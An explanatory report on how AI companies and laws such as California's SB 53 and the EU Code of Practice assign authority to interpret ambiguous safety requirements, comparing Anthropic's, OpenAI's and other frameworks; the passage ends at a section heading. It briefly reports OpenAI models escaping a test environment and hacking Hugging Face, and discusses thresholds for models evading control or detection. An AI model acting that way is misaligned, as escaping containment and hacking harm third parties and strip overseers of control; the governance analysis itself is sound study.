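# Who inside AI companies decides what an ambiguous safety requirement means

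## What makes a safety requirement ambiguous, and which departments handle it

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, follow safety requirements in laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and in their own safety frameworks, where they publish how they assess severe risks from their models and what safeguards they apply as a result. Most of these requirements concern large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Someone in the company has to decide what a requirement means before engineers can act on it. A requirement is ambiguous when its text has two or more defensible readings that lead to different engineering decisions. Interpretive authority is the power to decide which reading staff must follow.

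Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an ambiguous requirement in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, set a threshold for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. A team would check the first by tracking capability scores across successive models and comparing the trend with earlier years, and the second by measuring how much work researchers get through with and without AI help.

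The two checks can give different answers about the same model. In a worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold. If researchers instead became twice as productive, and this squared the algorithmic gain while computing power grew as before, the total would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold. That passes the second check but falls far short of the first. Anthropic chose the first reading in April 2026. The choice affects which models pass the threshold and count as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model.

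### Four sources of ambiguity

Vague words are the most familiar source of ambiguity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which model providers can sign to show compliance with the EU AI Act, allows signatories to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models, are "acceptable". The Code does not set an acceptable level. Each signatory defines and justifies its own measurable tiers of risk, so two companies could get identical test results, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but deciding what is suitable and what is necessary still requires judgement. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk depends on whether a model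 would "materially contribute" to mass harm, but the text, available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, does not specify how large a contribution is material.

Staff may also understand a duty but not know which models or uses it covers. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If a team updates a model every few weeks, the meaning of "substantially" determines how often it must write a report. The legislature left that decision to the companies, which must describe in their frameworks how they make it. The same term can also cover different events in different parts of the statute. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the theft causes only property damage, that is a "critical safety incident"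 in the chapter on whistleblowers but not in the chapter on reporting incidents to the state.

A requirement's logic is unclear when it joins several conditions and a reader cannot tell whether all of them must hold. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by two conditions, and both must hold. A single incident must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Yet Wharton's *SB 53*, an explainer by Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. A team working from the explainer would treat any risk of a model evading control as catastrophic, without first asking whether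 mass harm could follow, as the statute requires.

That is an error in a summary, and the statute has the correct wording. Anthropic's research threshold is harder to interpret because the policy itself is ambiguous. In version 3.4, one way to cross the threshold is for progress to double and for automation to be a plausible cause, "such that continuation of the trend" seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The last clause could be a third condition, which would require staff to forecast future progress, or it could just explain the second. The changelog suggests it is a third condition, since Anthropic writes there that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic also concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".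 The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on whether two conditions both had to be met.

People can agree on what a requirement means and still disagree about what would prove that the company has met it. Anthropic recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the decision about whether a model has reached a risk threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The burden of proof then determines what happens after an inconclusive test. The release goes ahead if staff must show that the model is dangerous, but is delayed or requires stronger safeguards if they must show that it is safe. OpenAI says it has treated models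 as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but offers that as an example of caution, not as a rule. Anthropic says it determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but concedes that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Rules, standards and the case for open wording

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which state the aim and leave the answer to judgement. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. SB 53 contains both. The phrase "materially contribute" is a standard. The law's rules define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and they require developers to report a critical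 safety incident within 15 days.

Rules let engineers know what is expected before they start work, but they become outdated, and they tempt people to stay just within the limit. For the first reason, California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Numerical thresholds can also be more arbitrary than they look. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a July 2025 draft that set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the enacted law lowered that figure to 50.

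Safety requirements are usually worded openly because the technology changes quickly. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the EU AI Act to argue more generally that abstract requirements can survive developments nobody predicted, but create uncertainty for the developers and auditors who have to turn them into tests. It also argues that some of this uncertainty is useful, because companies, regulators and standards bodies learn by negotiating over what the words should mean, and settling the meaning too early would cut that learning short.

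This argument is theoretical, and it seems to require all of those parties to take part. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that technical standards meant to spell out the Act's duties were still missing when they wrote. Until outsiders supply a meaning, the company's own reading applies. Drafters in both jurisdictions left some guidance for doubtful cases. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice accept that they should interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and SB 53 has a clause calling for a liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes". This guidance should rule out readings that defeat the point of a duty, but it helps less where both readings serve the purpose, as with Anthropic's doubled rate of progress.

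### The departments

No one department has all the knowledge needed to interpret an ambiguous requirement. A lawyer may know how a court would approach "materially contribute" but not whether a given test score shows a material contribution, and the reverse is usually true of a safety researcher. The table covers the eight groups that most often take part in the decision. Company documents describe some of these groups' formal powers but say very little about how companies pay or promote them, so the column on rewards is inferred from each group's ordinary work, as is much of the column on blocking.

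| Group | What it knows | What it probably earns credit for | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Statutes, court decisions, how a regulator might read a sentence | Avoiding lawsuits and penalties without slowing the business much | Public statements, filings, contracts, framework wording |
| Compliance | Which duties apply, when, and what records show that staff met them | Complete records and clean audits | Sign-off on a required step |
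| Public policy | What legislators intended and what they may do next | Workable laws and good relations with governments | Little directly, though it can argue against a public commitment |
| Safety research | What models can do and how far to trust a test | Sound evaluations, and often finishing them on schedule | A favourable risk assessment |
| Security | Likely attackers and weak points around model weights | The absence of breaches | Access to systems and models |
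| Product | Users, rivals' releases, the cost of delay | Launches, usage and revenue | Engineering time for a safeguard |
| Executives | Strategy, finances, the whole range of risks | Growth and the company's standing | The launch itself |
| Board | Mostly what executives report to it | The company's long-term health and, at some companies, its mission | Decisions that need its consent |

The available documents show overlapping authority. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, but the heads of safety, security and compliance can propose them. Anthropic assigns judgement calls on interpretation to a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Departments can also conflict over a single duty. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks but lets them redact trade secrets. Wharton's explainer warns that legal, intellectual property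 and public affairs staff will have to coordinate closely to comply without accidental disclosures.

Unlike most other departments, public policy staff can try to change the text of a requirement instead of interpreting it. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the incident fell outside SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

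The EU Code of Practice evidently assumes that rewards affect judgement. It recommends that executives who run research or product manage the risks their work creates, and that a different executive, with no responsibility for research or product, monitor how they do it. It also lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among the signs of a healthy risk culture. A company can satisfy the Code with a different division of responsibility, as long as it is clear.

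### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a framework covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models. They must summarise their risk assessments in the transparency reports and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, and protects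 employees who report dangers.

The legislature set no maximum level of risk. A large developer writes its own framework and decides what it means, but failing to comply with it violates the statute and can bring a civil penalty. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to prefer vague commitments, since precise ones are easier for the state to check. It is hard to tell from outside how often companies choose vague wording for that reason.

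Both Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal documents from their older voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the new laws, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, which is harms on the order of existential threats. It deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. An Anthropic employee therefore needs to know which document a colleague has in mind to know which meaning the colleague intends.

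artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the EU Code of Practice is voluntary and that providers can show compliance with the AI Act by other means. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a margin for error. If any is not, the provider must add safeguards and hold back the model until it is. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities and send its framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models, with a report on each model that justifies the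 decision to proceed. That justification is the main difference from California, where a company only has to publish a summary of its assessments and results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted.

### From legal text to outside review

A requirement reaches a model in stages, starting with the legal text and then the company's restatement of it, and its meaning can change at each stage. SB 53 refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while OpenAI's framework refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits injuries. The difference may not matter legally, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example and states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an engineer who read only the sentence about fatalities would apply a narrower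 threshold than the law's.

Someone at the company then decides how to interpret the requirement. There is usually no public record of this stage, but *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an idea of it. METR marked which clauses came from the EU Code and which from SB 53, and where the Code was unclear about what a framework must contain, it added a note beginning "We interpret this requirement". Next, engineers build a test or a control. In METR's sample, the test for a model "that could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks" is whether it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The results go to the people who decide whether to launch the model. Regulators, courts and outside reviewers may examine the company's interpretation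 only after that, when the model is often already in use.

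## Company safety frameworks and the people they name as interpreters

An engineer at an AI company is more likely to work from the company's own framework than from a statute, and the framework's drafters have already made many choices about what the law means. Those choices carry unusual weight under SB 53 because the state can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework. The framework also shapes the transparency report published with each new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that this report must include the catastrophic risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework". Whoever interprets the framework therefore decides much of what the state requires of the company, until a regulator or court objects.

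Company frameworks have also influenced the law. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine expected that developers would count as complying if they already put the required information in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Some companies are therefore interpreting duties modelled on their own earlier practice, and their staff will probably tend to read those duties as describing what they already do.

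Legal text can change when a company adapts it for its own framework, as it did in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI wrote the framework for both California and the EU, so it uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. The harmful manipulation category comes from the EU Code of Practice and has no equivalent in California's SB 53. OpenAI took from SB 53 the crimes a model might commit without human oversight (murder, assault, extortion and theft) and placed them under loss of control. The statute treats committing such a crime and evading control as separate routes to catastrophic risk. The regrouping could matter because a team that tests only for loss of control might not look for theft by a model that is carrying out its operator's instructions, since nobody has obviously lost control of that model.

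OpenAI repeats other statutory language almost unchanged. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its processes. OpenAI says it maintains "internal governance structures and practices" designed to meet the law and ensure implementation. This statement does not identify who decides what the duty means.

Covering two laws in one document also makes it harder to tell which commitments California can enforce. OpenAI's framework includes commitments on manipulation only because of the EU Code. OpenAI describes the document as its California framework for catastrophic risks as the state defines them, which suggests that California cannot enforce the manipulation commitments. A lawyer for the state could reply that the penalty applies to the whole framework.

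### Why OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents

Anthropic addresses its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the framework to 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. When Anthropic announced the two documents, it wrote that the policy would reflect what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

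Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and its legal compliance framework overlap only in part. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic handles in the compliance framework. Anthropic's summary of that framework does not mention automated research.

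OpenAI also has two frameworks that cover different risks. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists nuclear and radiological threats among its "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet test for in the same way. The Frontier Governance Framework groups nuclear and radiological threats with biological and chemical ones, though OpenAI says there that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. That framework also adds manipulation and a broader category of loss of control.

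A company can reasonably keep two documents. If it had only one, a state could fine it for breaking any ambitious promise in it, so its lawyers would have a reason to remove those promises. Anthropic also argues that covering every legal obligation in its scaling policy would distract from the risks it considers most important. Keeping the documents separate lets safety staff revise thresholds as they learn, without each revision having legal consequences.

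The drawback is that a company's most demanding promises may be in its voluntary policy, which the state cannot enforce. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments. Two months later it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. GovAI describes the first version as also committing it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic made the change openly and gave reasons, but because the commitment was in a voluntary policy, SB 53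 probably did not prohibit removing it.

### When the two documents define a risk differently

Suppose a safety researcher concludes that a model could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property and kills nobody. This is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because the damage from a single incident exceeds $1 billion and the conduct is on the statute's list. It also falls within OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which uses the same $1 billion figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, however, limits "severe harm" to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attack falls well short of that monetary threshold, which is at least 200 times higher than the $1 billion figure. It probably also isn't "catastrophic" under Anthropic's scaling policy, which uses the word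 for harms on the order of existential threats.

A researcher at either company could therefore write "no catastrophic risk found" in an internal memo and be right under the voluntary document. If a colleague then copied the sentence into a transparency report, it would be wrong under the law. The company would have to rely on SB 53's good-faith exception to excuse an error caused by different uses of the same term.

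OpenAI presents its Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law, but the law covers less severe harms than the framework does. Following the framework whenever the two conflict therefore isn't always the stricter choice. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. That is a sensible way to allocate attention, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular finding belongs in a legal report.

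The Preparedness Framework, however, sets stricter consequences than the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is called "Critical" in the first and "Tier 3" in the second. Both define it, in almost the same words, as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework does not require a halt at Tier 3. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and allows continued development and internal use where the risk is acceptable.

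In September 2026 OpenAI applied the stricter label for the first time. Its *Path to Astra* reports that the company now believes its Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given how close the wording is, the same finding would seem to put Astra in Tier 3, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not state that the tiers and the older levels correspond. In this case the voluntary promise restricts OpenAI more, and the state has no obvious way to enforce it.

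The labels match less well for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" in the Preparedness Framework if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The nearest equivalent in the other document, Tier 2 for loss of control, describes a model that does the work of a human expert and can also reliably evade detection. A very productive model that couldn't reliably evade detection could reach High without reaching Tier 2. If a manager asked whether it was "a level-two model", two colleagues could give different answers, each citing a published document.

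OpenAI has a third set of definitions for incidents. Its internal response plan uses terms "optimized for operational decision-making", and staff then analyse each incident to see whether the law requires a report. Starting with a broad category and narrowing it later is sensible, because responders should not have to interpret a statute while handling an incident. But this leaves the legal interpretation until last, and the framework does not identify who makes it.

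Part of the decision process in OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is set out in its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework refers readers to Appendix B of the voluntary one for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the voluntary framework. A change to Appendix B could alter who decides under the legal framework without any change to the legal framework's text. OpenAI has promised to publish material updates to the legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but it is ambiguous whether a change made only in the appendix would count as one.

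### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's voluntary policy explicitly names the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as its interpreter. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as the latest version in early December, the RSO is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees its implementation and the resources for it, and receives reports of violations.

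Such a post tells staff whom to ask. One person answers every question, so the answers should be fairly consistent, and if a reading turns out badly it is clear who made it. The drawback is that the interpreter is also a decision-maker, a conflict of interest that would usually require a judge to step aside. For example, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed in public. If staff disagree about what "significantly" means, the RSO can settle the matter, but the RSO also approves deployment decisions and is responsible for seeing that the work has enough resources.

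The policy partly protects against an RSO who reads it too generously. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones. In early 2026 Anthropic also introduced a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. This seems well suited to ambiguous requirements, since an employee who is unsure what a sentence means may not want to accuse anyone of breaking it.

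Anthropic's policy does not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to record or publish interpretations. Outsiders learn of a reading when it affects a published risk report or when Anthropic changes the text. Some of the best direct evidence of how staff read the policy comes from a review that Anthropic published in October 2024, after the policy's first year. The policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy. Staff replaced them with tasks they considered better, though Anthropic acknowledged that one reading of the policy required amending it first. Staff also finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval that the policy had defined ambiguously. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk, then clarified the text and lengthened the interval to six months.

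This is a company's account of its own conduct, and the three-day lapse is minor. The replaced tasks are more interesting because the change could be treated either as an application of the policy, which staff could make themselves, or as an amendment, which needed a formal process. People who believe they have a better test, as Anthropic's staff apparently did, will naturally prefer the reading that lets them use it.

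The boundary between amendment and interpretation is still hard to draw, because the same revision can look like either. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. An interpretation needs only the RSO. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its research threshold after readers had pointed out an ambiguity, and wrote on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic again called the April changes mostly clarifications, but added that this one involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent. Anthropic formally amended the policy, which also put the new reading on the public record.

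Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the current RSO or specify who appoints or can remove one.

### What Anthropic's executives, board and trust can decide

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. Its own experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and both the draft and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A staff member's dissenting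 interpretation can therefore reach the board even if the two executives reject it, but only after they have made their decision.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. The policy gives Claude no formal role in the approval.

The board and trust gain a veto in one situation. Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement is a check on an argument that is convenient for a company that wants to proceed. However, the policy does not assign anyone to decide whether the argument played a major role. That question of interpretation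 would fall to the RSO by default, so the person whose authority the rule limits may also decide whether the rule applies.

Anthropic handled redactions differently. A public risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to judge Anthropic's conclusions. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report qualifies, so the executives cannot avoid the label by reading the definition narrowly if the trust reads it broadly. This is probably the best-designed interpretive rule in either company's documents, because it ensures that the more cautious reading applies when people disagree about vague words.

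Its effect is limited because outside review is required only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research. The policy assigns that decision to "we", so no single party can trigger that condition. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review whether or not the conditions are met.

Ordinary employees are a further check, but the policy now guarantees fewer of them access to the full risk reports. Until July 2026, it required Anthropic to share unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Now Anthropic must share them with at least 200 people and give the rest of that group a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The change may leave a smaller and more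 senior group able to compare the full text with the public version and complain if a redaction hides something important.

The board's independence depends on who elects it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October in preparation for selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs it. Anthropic announced former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as the trust's newest member.

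In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right on the second point, the trustees may be well able to notice a conflict of interest but less able to challenge the RSO's reading of a technical threshold, unless they take advice from someone outside the company.

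### OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and lawyers

OpenAI divides the work among more people and doesn't explicitly give any of them the power to interpret the requirements. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Appendix B defines leadership as the chief executive, currently Sam Altman, or someone he designates. It also allows the board to reverse a decision.

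The SAG's one power beyond giving advice is approving threat models, OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. This approval comes early and probably attracts less attention than a launch, but it affects everything that follows. If the approved threat model for biological weapons concerns novices making known agents, evaluators will test whether a model helps novices, and evidence that it helps experts will seem less relevant. So although the SAG cannot make the final decision about a model, it may have considerable influence over which risks that decision considers.

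Lawyers have a larger formal role in the legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The general counsel, the chief compliance officer, the chief information security officer, the SAG, executive leadership and the heads of safety systems and preparedness can all propose changes to it. OpenAI's legal team oversees the process, determines which updates are needed to keep the document adequate, and decides which factors to consider in the framework's yearly assessment. These powers apply to the text and not to particular models, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because the legal team has to decide what a sentence means before it can decide whether the sentence needs changing.

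OpenAI sends material changes to its legal framework "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI's wording requires only that these bodies see the changes, though they can presumably object. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the voluntary policy.

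OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for complying with SB 53, while the Irish board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Both use the same framework, so the Irish directors could in principle conclude that a risk is unacceptable in Europe while the American leadership accepts it elsewhere. OpenAI could then release a model in one market and hold it back in the other, but the framework has no procedure for settling a disagreement about what its wording means.

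The job titles in these documents can also go out of date within months. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives the head of preparedness the right to propose changes. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

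In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team remains. The division of responsibility may matter more for interpretation. Terms such as "severe harm" and "meaningful" apply across all the risk categories, so three leaders may interpret them differently unless someone above them compares their interpretations. That person would be Jain, according to OpenAI's account. OpenAI's statement does not specify whether anyone still holds the title of head of preparedness.

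### What the EU Code asks companies to assign

Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It distinguishes four kinds: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. A board committee or another suitable independent body is responsible for oversight. Heads of research or product own the risk, and preferably a different executive monitors it. An internal auditor or outside assessor provides assurance that the system works. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the division of responsibility in the framework they send to the AI Office.

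The list does not include interpretation, which could plausibly belong to either of two roles. If deciding what "acceptable" means is part of managing a risk, it belongs to the risk's owner, who may be the head of product. If it is part of checking how well the owner manages the risk, it belongs to the monitoring executive, who is not responsible for launching a product. The Code leaves each company to decide which of them interprets the rules.

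Anthropic's RSO has some of the duties of both an owner and a monitor, since the post involves approving deployments and overseeing compliance. If Kaplan still holds it while serving as chief science officer, the interpreter also has senior responsibility for research, a combination the Code advises against for a monitor. That would not necessarily breach the Code, which allows other arrangements, and Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to somebody else for EU purposes. OpenAI's public framework names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited as the oversight body but does not name an owner or a monitor. It is a public summary, so the version that goes to the AI Office may be more specific.

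SB 53 requires less. A developer must describe its internal governance practices, but it does not have to separate the people who manage a risk from those who check them, or designate anyone with authority to decide what the framework means.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that identify decision-makers in varying detail. None has a clause on interpretation like Anthropic's. All four predate SB 53's entry into force, and the companies may have reassigned responsibilities since then. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 assigned "appropriate" corporate bodies to approve the response to a dangerous capability, and listed three internal councils as examples. It does not specify which council would prevail if they disagreed, or who decides which one is appropriate.

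Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025 and unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, is more definite. Under it, the executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* from the same month leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* from xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, used "risk owners", each responsible for one area of risk. That resembles the EU Code's idea of ownership, and xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code at all, so Commitment 8 does not apply to it.

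| Company and document | Who interprets the text | Who accepts the risk | Who else has a formal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | The RSO | The chief executive and the RSO; the board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No interpreter named; the SAG oversees the framework | The chief executive or a designate | The SAG recommends safeguards; the board can reverse decisions |
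| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No interpreter named; the legal function oversees changes | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Two boards receive material changes for oversight |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | No interpreter named | One or more internal councils | The AGI Safety Council reviews implementation |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | No interpreter named | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The board and internal audit |
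| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | No interpreter named | A leadership team | Reviewers from several disciplines |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No interpreter named | No single decision-maker named | Risk owners manage separate areas |

Where the second column is blank, the text is interpreted by whoever has to act on it first, or by whoever can overrule that person. An employee who disagrees has no designated person to appeal to. An evaluator at one of these companies who reads "meaningful" strictly can put that reading into a test. If a vice president reads it more loosely a month later, the framework does not specify which of them was entitled to decide.

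## Two disputed requirements at OpenAI, from text to release

OpenAI does not say in either of its frameworks who decides what an ambiguous requirement means. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, challenged the company's reading of both frameworks. One challenge was about whether OpenAI needed safeguards against GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, acting on its own inside the company. The other was about risk tiers that OpenAI described in May and then left out of its reports on new models. Both disputes became public only after OpenAI had released the models.

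### The clause on misalignment safeguards

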